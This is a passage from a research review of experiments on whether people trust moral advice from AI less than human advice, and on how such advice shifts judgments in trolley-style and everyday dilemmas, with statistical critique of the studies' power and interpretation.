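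This fits the idea that people infer an advisor's character from advice to kill. However, Bostyn and colleagues found the opposite in their trust games: after accounting for agreement, people trusted utilitarian partners slightly more. Both remaining effects are small, and one concerns advisors while the other concerns partners in a game for money. The effect of agreement is a much more reliable finding.

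### Whether utilitarian advice hurts an AI more

The effect of utilitarian advice on trust did not differ significantly between AI and human advisors in either experiment. The table gives the p-values for the interaction between advisor identity and advice type. Each p-value is the probability of seeing an interaction at least as large as the one observed if there were none.

| Outcome | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
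|---|---|---|
| Trust | .059 | .129 |
| Willingness to trust on other issues | .231 | .073 |
| Blame for following the advice | not significant | .428 |
| Trust where the harm is a means, adjusted for agreement | .167 | .019 |
| Trust in the other dilemmas, adjusted for agreement | not significant | not significant |

Only one of the ten tests is significant at the usual .05 level, and only after adjusting for agreement. In that test, which covers the baby and motorcyclist dilemmas in the second experiment, utilitarian advice lowered trust in the human more than in the AI.

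Press coverage probably gives readers the opposite impression, that people hold utilitarian advice against machines in particular. The trade magazine Medical Economics wrote that AI advisors "faced even greater skepticism" when they applied utilitarian principles. The University of Kent titled its summary "People are wary of AI giving moral advice — especially when it's utilitarian". Both statements are defensible if they only compare a utilitarian AI with a deontological one.

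The paper's abstract is easy to misread this way because it describes the aversion to AI advisors as "particularly the case" when advisors of either kind gave utilitarian advice. The University of Kent's press release, *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions*, more clearly describes people as valuing advisors, "human or AI", who put individuals ahead of abstract outcomes.

The single significant result is weak evidence by itself. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 40%. These tests are not independent, since the same people answered several of the questions, but the result could still be a false positive.

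However, the interaction was in the same direction in the first experiment, which used the same two means dilemmas with the same wording. Combining the two adjusted tests with equal weight gives a p-value of about .008. Because this calculation was made after seeing the results, it justifies a larger study but should not be treated as a finding.

#### Too few people for a small interaction

Myers and Everett chose their sample size by simulation. They estimated that 1,050 participants would give them an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.3, which they call small to medium. The interaction for trust in the first experiment was only 0.17, and the significant one in the second was 0.23. (For the unadjusted interaction in the second experiment, the paper prints an effect of 2.31, which must be a misprint because it repeats the test statistic beside it.)

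If the 80% figure applies to this interaction, the first experiment had only slightly more than a one in three chance of detecting an effect of 0.17. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so an 80% chance of detecting this effect would require about 3,300 people. The non-significant results are therefore evidence against a large interaction, but they provide little evidence about a small one.

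These two experiments give no evidence that utilitarian advice seems especially cold when it comes from something that cannot feel. If it did, one would expect a large interaction between the type of advisor and the type of advice.

### What people expect an AI to recommend

In the second experiment, Myers and Everett also asked participants how surprising the advice was. Participants found deontological advice more surprising from an AI and utilitarian advice more surprising from a human. So people expect an AI to be utilitarian, at least in dilemmas of this kind.

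Participants also trusted advisors less when they found the advice more surprising, especially when the advice was utilitarian. If surprise itself lowers trust, an AI that refuses to endorse a killing would gain less trust from refusing than a human would. This could explain why the penalty for utilitarian advice might be smaller for an AI.

In one version of the Bayesian account, people think an unreliable chatbot is biased toward advice that saves the most lives. This version predicts a larger penalty for utilitarian advice when it comes from an AI, but the ratings tend in the opposite direction. The link between surprise and distrust doesn't establish that surprise causes distrust, because participants rated their surprise after reading the advice, and someone who dislikes a recommendation may call it surprising for that reason.

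#### Good advice as a fluke

Participants in both experiments also said whether they expected to agree with the advisor on a different moral problem in future. Agreeing with the advice raised this expectation much more when it came from a human than when the same advice came from an AI. Myers and Everett suggest that people saw good advice from an AI as more of a fluke.

People trusted an advisor most when they agreed with it now and expected to agree with it again. Low expectations of future agreement may therefore help explain why people rate a chatbot lower than a doctor even when both give them the advice they wanted. But participants rated the advisor's trustworthiness before predicting whether they would agree with it in future, so those who already distrusted the AI may have predicted less agreement because of that distrust.

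#### Guessing which advisor is the machine

In one of the last two experiments on expectations, 189 participants rated the trustworthiness of the advisors from the consistency tests described earlier, which used the baby dilemma. One advisor's advice depended on the number of lives at stake, another's depended on whether a hand or a pillow was used, and another always refused the sacrifice. Participants learned that at least one advisor was an AI only after giving their ratings.

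Participants most trusted the advisor who always refused, and they also thought it was the most likely to be human. They least trusted the advisor swayed by the pillow and thought it was the most likely to be an AI. Myers and Everett had predicted that people would most trust the advisor who responded to the number of lives.

This design could not show whether people trusted an advisor for being consistent or for refusing to endorse killing, because the only fully consistent advisor was also the one who never endorsed it. Most participants also thought that smothering the baby was wrong even to save a hundred people, so they may have seen no good reason to change one's mind at that number.

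The final experiment, with 377 participants, dealt with both problems. In its dilemma, a masked man has planted explosives in a small company and offers to call off the explosion if an employee, James, kills a randomly chosen colleague. One variant replaces James with Julie, which should make no moral difference, and the other raises the number of people the killing would save from five to about 1,000. Myers and Everett also added a fourth advisor, who endorsed the killing every time.

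Almost half the participants (48.5%) picked this consistent utilitarian as the advisor most likely to be an AI, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. The largest group (38.2%) picked the advisor who always refused as the most likely to be human. Participants more often thought of an AI as a consistent utilitarian than as a source of random errors.

The advisor who always refused was again the most trusted, and the one who changed its answer for Julie was the least trusted. Participants agreed least with the consistent utilitarian but still trusted it more than the inconsistent advisor. People seem to notice when an advisor changes its mind for no good reason, which is some evidence that trust can reflect an advisor's quality even on questions without an agreed answer.

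Myers and Everett also conclude that people trust consistent advisors more than those who change their minds for good reasons, but the evidence for this is weaker. Trust in the consistent utilitarian did not differ significantly from trust in the advisor who changed its answer to save 1,000 people. Only the consistent refuser earned clearly more trust, so consistency may increase trust mainly when an advisor consistently refuses to kill.

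*A moral Turing test* provides further evidence that people associate AI with calculation. Participants read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a human or an LLM wrote each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. Words such as "lives" and "save" affected their guesses and how much they agreed with the justifications.

Participants agreed less with judgments they believed an AI had written, whether or not it had. They showed no overall preference for the human justifications, and in particularly difficult moral cases they favoured the AI-written ones. Believing that a text came from an AI seems to make people agree with it less, even when they like what it says. People may also attribute texts they dislike to an AI, so the influence could run in both directions.

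### Evidence from other countries

Myers and Everett tested only people living in the United Kingdom. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) extends the comparison to 6,896 people in 12 countries. It reports that people generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI, "particularly when the advice reflects utilitarian principles". An abstract of the study in the *Psychology & Psychiatry Journal*, a NewsRx publication, does not give effect sizes or name the countries.

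Read literally, this means that utilitarian advice widened the gap in trust between human and AI advisors, the opposite of what the one significant test in the British experiments suggested. But Myers and Everett's abstract used "particularly" in a similar way when utilitarian advice had lowered trust in both kinds of advisor. A study with almost 7,000 participants could settle the question, but its abstract does not report the interaction test needed to answer it.

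The same participants trusted the AI less but still tended to shift their moral judgments toward its advice, especially when the advice was deontological. Wolff similarly found that opposing advice, whether from an AI or a human, was especially likely to change people's decisions in sacrificial dilemmas when those decisions were utilitarian.

#### A warm or a businesslike chatbot

Unlike these experiments, "Not warm or cold, but appropriate", by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao, varied the advisor's manner. Dolan (2026) described the study in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, on the psychology news site PsyPost. The 447 participants, mostly young, urban and well-educated people in China, each chatted about personal stress with a chatbot built for the study. The chatbot was either warm, with expressions of care and emojis, or formal and efficient.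 Each chat ran for twenty turns and lasted about six minutes.

Participants then read a moral dilemma that either did or did not involve a risk of death. The chatbot gave a scripted recommendation either to accept harm to prevent a greater harm or to refuse to cause harm.

Warmth by itself had little effect on whether people saw the chatbot as capable of moral choice or moral feeling. People tended to trust the warm chatbot more when the stakes were low, but when lives were at risk they attributed more moral capacity to the formal one, particularly if it gave utilitarian advice. Overall, they attributed slightly more moral emotion to a chatbot that accepted harm to one person to save more people. Zhang suggests that they interpreted this as concern for the people who would be saved rather than cold calculation.

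These results suggest that utilitarian advice does not always make an AI seem heartless. The experiment had no human advisor, so it cannot show whether people judge AI differently from humans. It also divided participants into eight groups of about 56, one for each combination of two tones, two levels of severity and two kinds of advice. Those groups are small for detecting an effect of advice that depends on both tone and severity, so the finding about formal utilitarian chatbots in life-or-death cases needs to be replicated.

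### Trust in ability and trust in morals

A single question about trustworthiness combines at least two judgments. For example, a patient's daughter may think that a chatbot estimates her father's chances better than the ward doctor does, but doubt that it cares what happens to him. If she has to give one rating, the two opinions may cancel out.

Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, asked separately about moral trustworthiness and capability. Participants worked with a human expert and an AI on ethical decisions. The human or AI either advised them or made the decision under their supervision. Participants considered the human more morally trustworthy and the AI more capable. They accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often than the human's, so their reliance matched their trust in the AI's ability despite their doubts about its morals.

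Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023), in *From OECD to India*, repeated the exercise with 351 people from OECD countries, mostly in Europe and North America, and 302 from India. Participants played drone operators who either rescued people or defended against a terrorist attack. They had 30 seconds for each of eight decisions, half with a human expert and half with an AI.

Each decision offered three options. One sensible option had the highest expected number of lives saved, and another had the best chance of saving at least one person, so there was no single right answer. The experts recommended these two equally often and never gave plainly bad advice.

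Participants then rated both experts on a scale with separate parts for capacity trust (whether the expert is reliable and capable) and moral trust (whether it is sincere and ethical). The table shows the differences in average ratings.

| Measure | OECD countries | India |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity trust | AI higher by 0.52 | Human higher by 0.24 |
| Moral trust | Human higher by 0.63 | Human higher by 0.65 |
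| How often people followed the advice | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

Both samples doubted the AI's morals almost equally, but they held opposite opinions of its ability. Culture may not explain this difference, because Agrawal and colleagues recruited the two samples on different platforms, and the Indian participants were on average ten years older, much more often male, and more than twice as likely to have studied mathematics. Adjusting for these characteristics hardly changed the differences in trust, but the two online workforces could still differ in other ways.

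People's trust in an expert's ability or morality did not predict which expert they relied on. OECD participants thought the AI was more capable but less moral than the human, and Indian participants thought it was worse on both, yet each group followed the AI and the human about equally often. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that people relied more on the AI, but since this experiment did not, their result may not be robust.

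Participants also rated how responsible each party was for the outcome, from 1 to 7. OECD participants gave the AI about 2.6 and the human expert about 4.3. Indian participants gave them 4.5 and 5.1, and also held the AI's programmers and sellers more responsible than OECD participants did. Both groups held themselves highly responsible, whichever expert advised them. OECD participants thus saw a human expert as sharing more of the responsibility than an AI, which may be related to why British participants placed more blame on a person who followed an AI's advice.

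#### An interaction limited to ability

Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, used the same trust scale and paired each type of advisor with each type of advice. In their story, a train without brakes is about to kill four miners, and a repairman could switch it onto a side rail, where it would kill one. He asks his assistant, who is either a human or a robot, for an opinion, and the assistant recommends either switching the train or leaving it alone.

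Participants trusted both the human and the robot assistant more when the assistant recommended the sacrifice, as one would expect when the harm is a side effect. Moral trust averaged about 4.5 out of 7 for the human and about 3.7 for the robot, with no interaction between the type of assistant and its recommendation.

Capacity trust followed a different pattern:

| Advisor | Advice to switch the train | Advice to leave it alone |
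|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Robot | 5.2 | 3.9 |

Participants rated the robot as more capable than the human when both recommended saving the four miners and, if anything, less capable when both did not. A quirk of the rating scale could change the size of the gap but not reverse it, so people seem to have interpreted the same advice differently depending on who gave it. This fits the idea that people expect a machine to save the most lives and judge it defective when it doesn't.

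The evidence for the interaction is modest. The data favoured a model with an interaction over one without it by a factor of 3.8, just above the 3 that Starr and colleagues required. The evidence that the human who advised leaving the train alone had an advantage was inconclusive. Each group had only 71 to 77 people. The researchers also excluded 39% of the participants assigned to the robot because those participants rejected it as a target of blame. Those who remained were willing to treat a robot as something like a moral agent, and they may hold it to different standards than other people would.

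Still, the result leans the same way as Myers and Everett's, with utilitarian advice doing relatively better when it came from a machine. A study with several thousand participants that measured capacity trust and moral trust separately could show whether the tendency is real and whether it concerns only how competent the machine seems.

### Written cases and live advice

Giving participants identical advice attributed to different sources is the best way to measure how much the label "AI" lowers an advisor's ratings. In the British experiments, the label lowered ratings every time.

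But giving the AI and human advisors the same words also removes whatever a real chatbot would do better or worse than a person. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with either an LLM or another human before deciding what to give. They rated the LLM as more trustworthy, rational, convincing and sycophantic. The LLMs had shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often. People can rate an advisor lower because it is labeled as AI and still prefer the advice that chatbots actually produce, but experiments that use one-sentence justifications measure only the effect of the label.

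Whether people trust an AI more than a human also depends on which human it is compared with. Myers and Everett compared the AI with a human expert who had extensive training in difficult moral cases, and few people have access to such an expert. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, found that people in China and the United States trusted AI less than those close to them but more than distant others. An AI that is trusted less than an ethics expert or a best friend might therefore be trusted more than a stranger. Trusting the human more also doesn't mean rejecting the AI altogether, since Myers and Everett's participants tended to rate the AI's trustworthiness above the midpoint of the scale.

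Ratings are least useful for predicting what people will do. Landes and colleagues found that LLMs were as persuasive as humans, even though people trusted the LLMs less. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, drone operators followed both experts equally often, regardless of which one they trusted more. Cheung's participants instead trusted the LLM more than the human, but they donated no differently whether they talked to the LLM, talked to the human, or got no advice.

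## Experiments that measure whether moral advice changes judgments

Researchers often test whether advice affects people's decisions by giving different groups opposite recommendations and comparing their judgments. The economists and ethicists Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl were running such experiments before ChatGPT existed.

### An algorithm that imitated convicts

In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2021) asked people in the United States to choose between a friend and a stranger. Each participant played a recruiter deciding whom to hire, a prosecutor deciding whose firm to raid, or a health official filling the next place on a kidney waiting list. An advisor told them either that favouring the friend was acceptable or that it was unacceptable. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that they would decide in favour of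 the stranger. The instructions said that nobody would learn whether they had followed the advice.

In three experiments with 1,593 participants, the researchers varied how they described the advisor. The table shows how much the advice changed people's judgments and how many people leaned toward the friend after each kind of advice.

| Advisor | Effect of the advice (points out of 100) | Favoured the friend when told it was unacceptable | Favoured the friend when told it was acceptable |
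|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 16.0 | 23% | 43% |
| Algorithm imitating impartial humans | 12.8 | 20% | 34% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 11.0 | 21% | 32% |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 17.5 | 15% | 36% |
| Convicted criminal | 1.6 | 28% | 27% |

Participants ignored the human convict's advice, but advice from an algorithm that copied convicts influenced them about as much as advice from an impartial human. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people overtrust AI.

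The researchers ran the two convict conditions one after the other instead of assigning people to them at random, which weakens the comparison because the people recruited for each could have differed. Still, the 16-point gap is more than three times its standard error, and a difference in recruits could explain it only if the two groups differed in how they respond to advice, not just in how much they favour their friends.

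The gap is harder to interpret because an algorithm pools many people's judgments, whereas a convict is one person with a criminal record. Participants may also have assumed that the algorithm's designers had checked the result. A fairer comparison would be with a human advisor who had learned ethics by studying convicts' judgments.

### ChatGPT's two answers to the trolley problem

In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they then showed one of six such answers to each of 1,851 US residents and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a human moral advisor. Participants judged either the footbridge dilemma or the switch dilemma,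 in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one.

The advice changed judgments in both dilemmas, and in the footbridge dilemma it determined which answer the majority gave. Naming ChatGPT as the source made no significant difference. The footbridge result was borderline, however (p = .054), and the human advisor appears to have had more influence there, judging by the test statistics.

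These results come from 767 people, 41% of those who took part. As planned, the researchers left out everyone who could not later recall both who had advised them and what the advice was. People who forget a recommendation have probably not thought about it much, so the effect across everyone who read the advice was probably smaller.

Krügel and colleagues also argue that people underestimate how much advice influences them. In the ChatGPT experiment, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it, and in the earlier experiments about three-quarters did. These figures alone don't show that anyone was mistaken, because reversing the impartial human's advice raised the share who favoured the friend only from 23% to 43%, and most participants could truthfully have said it made no difference to them. There is better evidence in the ChatGPT experiment, where the judgments people said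 they would have made without advice still differed depending on which advice they had read. Some participants must therefore have mistaken ChatGPT's view for their own.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, repeated the test in Japan with 1,814 people and added a group without advice (111 people from a separate survey), which the American experiment lacked. In the switch dilemma, 50.5% of that group approved of the sacrifice, and advice moved judgments in either direction, whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to an expert. In the footbridge dilemma, 22.5% approved without advice, and advice had no detectable effect.

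Ikeda suggests that logical arguments may not overcome people's strong feelings about pushing someone off a bridge, perhaps particularly in Japan. The two analyses also differed in that Ikeda included all participants, while Krügel and colleagues kept only those who remembered the advice.

The finding that ChatGPT contradicts itself is out of date. Wolff cites later work by Coleman and colleagues (2025) in which newer models gave more stable moral judgments. However, *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on the two trolley dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

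### Advice without reasons

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) found that people did not accept moral advice more readily when it included a justification, whether they believed the advice came from a chatbot or a human. ChatGPT usually argues for its recommendations, so the study tested whether people follow it because they find its arguments convincing. The 1,269 participants considered a single sacrificial dilemma and saw either a bare recommendation or one with a short justification.

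The researchers suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma, since someone who finds both options terrible may welcome any recommendation that settles the matter. *Justification optional* (2026), the journal version, states the conclusion more cautiously. Its title says only that ChatGPT's advice "can still influence" judgments.

Justified advice is also longer than a bare recommendation, and length alone might have an effect. Landes and colleagues, whose experiments all used more ordinary problems, controlled for length in their third experiment.

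### Everyday dilemmas and a deliberately bad chatbot

In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, 189 people in the United Kingdom considered six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants read four sentences of advice, either altruistic (keep the promise) or egoistic (take the higher price). The researchers generated all the advice with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, but told some participants that it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants then answered on a scale from −50 (egoistic) to 50 (altruistic).

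Participants who read egoistic advice answered about 13 points more egoistically than those who read altruistic advice, and the supposed source of the advice made no detectable difference. Participants still rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100).

Participants also rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, but only when the advice was altruistic. When both advisors gave egoistic advice, participants trusted them equally. Myers and Everett mostly failed to find this kind of interaction between advice type and advisor identity for utilitarian advice. The interaction may occur because people take altruistic advice as a sign of good character in a human but give a machine less credit for it. The result is tentative because the sample was small and the researchers had not preregistered the experiment.

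#### Trust destroyed, influence intact

The second experiment did more to separate trust from influence. Its 490 participants first answered one of two dilemmas. They then helped test a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions. It gave useful answers to half of them and useless answers to the other half. For example, one participant who asked about teammates who weren't pulling their weight was told that the group should hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three varieties of potted plants. Finally, all participants saw sensible advice on their original dilemma, taken from the first experiment, and answered the dilemma again.

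After two questions, participants rated the good chatbot's advice at 38 and the bad one's at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50. The table shows how much the final advice then changed their judgments, calculated from the coefficients that Landes and colleagues report.

| AdviceAI's earlier answers | Change after altruistic advice | Change after egoistic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 points more altruistic | 18 points more egoistic |
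| Absurd | 11 points more altruistic | 18 points more egoistic |

The gap between altruistic and egoistic advice was about 24 points for the good chatbot and 29 for the bad one. Given the margin of error, the absurd answers could have reduced the chatbot's influence by at most about 5 points. But they greatly reduced trust in it, and trust was still much lower at the end of the experiment.

Participants may have updated their opinion of the bad chatbot when they saw it give a sensible answer. By the end, their rating of its quality had recovered from −33 to about 1. They still rated it far below the good chatbot, but there was no matching difference in influence. The sizes of the shifts may not be typical, because the researchers chose two dilemmas on which advice had worked well in the first experiment.

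#### Good reasons, no reasons and squirrels

In the third experiment, 663 people answered a dilemma, had useful exchanges with AdviceAI, and then received egoistic advice. One group read the advice with good reasons. Another read the advice followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which made it as long as the other versions. The last group read the advice with absurd reasons, for example that laptops may become sentient and that "mythical fortune-telling squirrels" predicted a good outcome.

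The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points toward the egoistic option, while the absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues had not predicted that the absurd reasons would backfire, but the effect was large compared with its margin of error.

The researchers found no significant difference between good reasons and none, and conclude that good reasons added nothing, but their figures support only a weaker claim. People in these two groups moved 8.4 points on average. If the groups were of equal size, those who read good reasons moved about 10 points, about 3 more than those who read none. The margin of error on that difference is roughly plus or minus 4 points, so good reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect of the recommendation.

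Participants thought that reasons mattered. Those who read good reasons were more likely to say that the advice had made them rethink their answer. Most participants also denied that AdviceAI's recommendation was in itself a reason to change their minds. Landes and colleagues treat this as a gap between what people report and what influences them. That is plausible, but the experiment was not precise enough to prove the participants wrong.

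### Which recommendations change decisions

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) compared people who received advice with people who received none. In the first of four experiments, 1,168 people, mostly students, worked through a series of dilemmas. Wolff had ChatGPT write a recommendation and a short explanation for each option, and attributed them to either an AI or a human moral expert.

The table shows the odds that participants chose the deontological option, relative to the group without advice. If utilitarian advice worked, the value would be below 1.

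| Advice | Relative odds of a deontological choice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological, from an AI | 1.75 | 1.38 to 2.22 |
| Deontological, from a human | 1.78 | 1.40 to 2.27 |
| Utilitarian, from an AI | 0.98 | 0.80 to 1.21 |
| Utilitarian, from a human | 1.09 | 0.85 to 1.37 |

In a typical dilemma, deontological advice from either source raised the share of deontological choices from about 42% to 56%. Utilitarian advice made no detectable difference. The 12-country study mentioned earlier also reports that deontological advice had more influence than utilitarian advice.

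Wolff suggests that explaining utilitarian advice draws attention to the harm it involves, which makes people resist it. The experiment cannot test this, because all the advice came with an explanation. Utilitarian advice is also not always weak, since it worked in Ikeda's switch dilemma. Two of the eight dilemmas Wolff analysed were not moral dilemmas (one was about taking a train or a bus), so their options can hardly be called deontological.

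#### Following advice and being changed by it

Wolff's participants chose the recommended option equally often whether the advice was utilitarian or deontological. This is compatible with the table because a count of how often people "follow" advice includes everyone who already agreed with it. About 58% of people chose the utilitarian option without any advice, so utilitarian advice often matched a choice they would have made anyway.

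The same distinction helps reconcile two findings about everyday dilemmas. In Wolff's second experiment, 754 people considered everyday conflicts involving either someone close to them or a stranger. Both altruistic and egoistic advice affected their decisions, but they followed altruistic advice more often. In Landes and colleagues' second experiment, egoistic advice produced the larger changes. Most people lean toward the altruistic answer in such cases, so more of them already agree with altruistic advice, which leaves more room for egoistic advice to change their judgments.

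Wolff found no systematic difference between AI and human advice, whether the people involved were close or distant. Wolff had predicted that people would prefer human advice when a friend or relative was involved, because they would doubt that a machine understands relationships.

#### Changing a decision already made

In Wolff's fourth experiment, mentioned earlier, opposing advice from an AI or a human made people less likely to keep their first decision. Participants who found the advice helpful were more likely to change their minds, although people who have just changed their minds have a reason to call the advice helpful.

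### Advice to lie for money

Choices in these experiments had no real consequences, but *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib et al., 2024) used a decision that affected participants' pay. Participants rolled a die in private, so they could lie about the result without being caught, and they earned more for reporting a higher number. Before reporting, they read advice, written by people or a language model, that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty.

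Advice to lie made participants more dishonest, and AI advice had as large an effect as human advice. Wolff, reviewing this work, notes that the effect was the same when participants knew an algorithm had written the advice. Advice to be honest did not make them more honest, whether an AI or a human wrote it.

This suggests that people can treat advice as permission. The advice influenced participants when it recommended what would earn them more money, but not when following it would have cost them money. Earlier work by Krügel and colleagues on people who make decisions together with an algorithm suggests the same. According to Wolff, participants often used flawed advice to justify, after the fact, choices that benefited themselves.

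Leib and colleagues also compared advice actually written by an AI with advice actually written by people, rather than presenting the same text under two labels. Their finding that AI and human advice had equal influence therefore does not depend on participants believing a false label.

### Do people defer to any advice that seems good enough?

Landes and colleagues explain their results with a rule of thumb: people check a recommendation for obvious faults and accept it if it "seems good enough". On this account, they neither weigh the reasons carefully nor ask how reliable the advisor has been. This would be moral deference, because people would adopt a view on someone else's recommendation, but they would decide whether to defer separately for each answer.

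The rule explains why a chatbot could still persuade people a minute after talking nonsense about potted plants, but lost its influence when it mentioned squirrels. It also explains why people followed an algorithm that imitated convicts, since the advice itself was not odd.

It is harder to explain why the human convict, who gave the same advice as the algorithm, had almost no influence. People may have treated his criminal record as an obvious fault, but that would mean they do consider the source of advice, at least when it is a human with a serious enough fault.

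Some advice without obvious faults also fails. Ikeda had eight students rate arguments beforehand and chose ones that they found similarly persuasive, with an average of 8.2 out of 10. These arguments influenced people in the switch dilemma but not in the footbridge dilemma. Wolff's utilitarian advice was no less coherent than the deontological advice, yet it had little effect. The rule predicts nothing if its defenders count all rejected advice as not good enough, as they could with any advice to kill someone with your own hands. To test the rule, researchers would have to measure in advance how acceptable people find each piece of advice, and then see whether influence is roughly constant above some threshold.

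Participants may also have thought of the reasons that AdviceAI left out, rather than deferring to it. A bare recommendation to sell the laptop online draws attention to that option, and the extra $100 is an obvious reason to choose it. To test this, a researcher could give some participants the reasons without a recommendation. If their judgments shifted as much as those of participants who received the recommendation, deference would not be needed to explain the effect.

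Krügel and colleagues favour a third explanation, that advice relieves people of a hard choice. Ikeda's finding fits this: people who worry about making wrong decisions were more likely to say that advice had changed their answer, whether it came from ChatGPT or an expert. However, the finding relies on people's own accounts of what they would have answered without advice. The explanation would also account for why advice had an effect in the switch dilemma, where opinion was evenly split, but not in the footbridge dilemma, where most people already had a clear view.

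Each of these explanations may be true of some people. The experiments do show that a recommendation can change moral judgments without any supporting argument, and that a bad enough argument can make the recommendation backfire.

### Objections to the measured influence

#### Pleasing the researcher

Participants who read advice just before a question may guess that the researchers want them to follow it. Such demand effects would make both kinds of advisor look influential and hide any difference between them.

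Participants ignored the human convict and moved away from the absurd reasons, so simple obedience cannot fully explain the results. But they could have guessed that the researchers expected these responses. Landes and colleagues reduced this problem in their second experiment by telling participants that their job was to help improve a chatbot, which gave them less reason to think their own moral judgments were being tested.

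The results with real money suggest that demand effects have limits, since advice to be honest failed when honesty cost participants money. They also suggest that some advice has less effect on real choices than on hypothetical ones. For example, someone may be harder to persuade to sell their uncle the laptop for $200 if they would actually lose $100 by doing so.

#### Disguised authors

AI wrote the advice attributed to humans in the ChatGPT experiment by Krügel and colleagues, in Ikeda's experiment, and in the first experiments by Wolff and by Landes and colleagues. Presenting the same text under two labels works only if participants believe the labels. The advice attributed to Frederick Shields may not have sounded much like a philosopher's. Landes and colleagues also recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, some of whom may have been suspicious.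 If participants thought a machine wrote both texts, equal influence would be weak evidence of how they treat human advisors.

The memory questions that Krügel and colleagues asked can show whether participants remembered the label, but not whether they believed it. In Landes and colleagues' experiment, however, the label changed how participants rated the advisor's trustworthiness and reliability, so at least some of them must have believed it, or acted as though they did.

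#### No difference found and no difference

Most of these researchers conclude from a non-significant result that AI and human advice are equally influential. In the first experiment with friends and strangers, the impartial human moved people by 16 points, an estimated 3.4 points more than the algorithm did. The 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from 6.7 points in the algorithm's favour to 13.4 in the human's, so the algorithm could have been slightly more influential than the human or much less.

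Landes and colleagues' first experiment has the same problem. The advice moved people's judgments by about 13 points, but the margin of error on the difference between the two advisors was about 11 points. The researchers had chosen their sample size to compare group averages, not to detect an interaction.

In Wolff's study of over 7,000 decisions, deontological advice had almost the same effect whether it came from an AI or a human advisor. Other results suggest that human advice has more influence, though the difference was borderline for the footbridge dilemma. Ikeda asked people to choose between 90,000 yen now and 100,000 yen in a year. Advice from an economics expert persuaded them to take the smaller sum immediately, but advice from ChatGPT did not.

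Experiments would probably have detected a large human advantage by now, at least for written advice on hypothetical dilemmas, but a small one could still exist. To argue for equality directly, researchers would have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

### Why trust ratings and influence differ

In Landes and colleagues' second experiment, both advisors were chatbots. Participants trusted one far more than the other, but the less trusted chatbot had at most slightly less influence. The gap between trust and influence therefore does not depend on AI and human advice having exactly the same influence.

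One reason is that trust questions measure people's views of the advisor, while the dilemmas measure their judgments about the laptop and the uncle. Landes and colleagues' participants thought less of the AI than of the philosopher, but they rated the quality of the advice the same under either label. This fits the two-route theory of persuasion, but people may not have examined the argument closely, since a recommendation that merely looks sensible could have the same effect.

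People's general attitudes to AI also poorly predict whether its advice influences them. In Ikeda's experiment, people who trusted AI more were no more likely to say that its advice had changed their answer. Wolff found no link between accepting AI and following advice in the first experiment.

Trust seems to matter more when people have to choose between advisors. In Wolff's third experiment, participants saw advice from an AI and a human side by side. When the two agreed, most participants followed them. When they disagreed, participants favored neither advisor overall and relied mainly on what the advice recommended and how helpful they found it. But those who were more accepting of AI were more likely to side with it, and those who felt similar to the human advisor were more likely to side with the human. These preferences offset each other in the average, and they had little chance to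 affect decisions in experiments that offered only one advisor.

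## Experiments in which people choose an advisor or talk with one

Most of the experiments so far gave participants advice and told them where it came from. In everyday life, people can choose whom to ask, compare answers and reply to the advisor. When experiments allow some of this, AI advisors do much better than one would expect from the trust ratings.

### Judging advice without knowing who wrote it

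The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral problems in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had GPT-4 answer 20 of these problems. The newspaper published all 20 after OpenAI released the model in March 2023, so GPT-4 could not have learned Appiah's answers in training. The researchers also gave it one of his replies as an example, to make its style similar to his.

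The 187 raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and a panel of 18 academics and clergy. Some rated single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's answers scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, well within the margin of error. The others saw both answers and picked GPT-4's as the more useful one 57% of the time.

The people recruited online account for most of that preference. They picked the AI's answer 59.6% of the time, compared with 55.5% for the experts and 51.3% for the students. The rates for experts and students don't differ reliably from 50%. Only 11 experts made these choices, so their confidence interval runs from about 34% to 75%.

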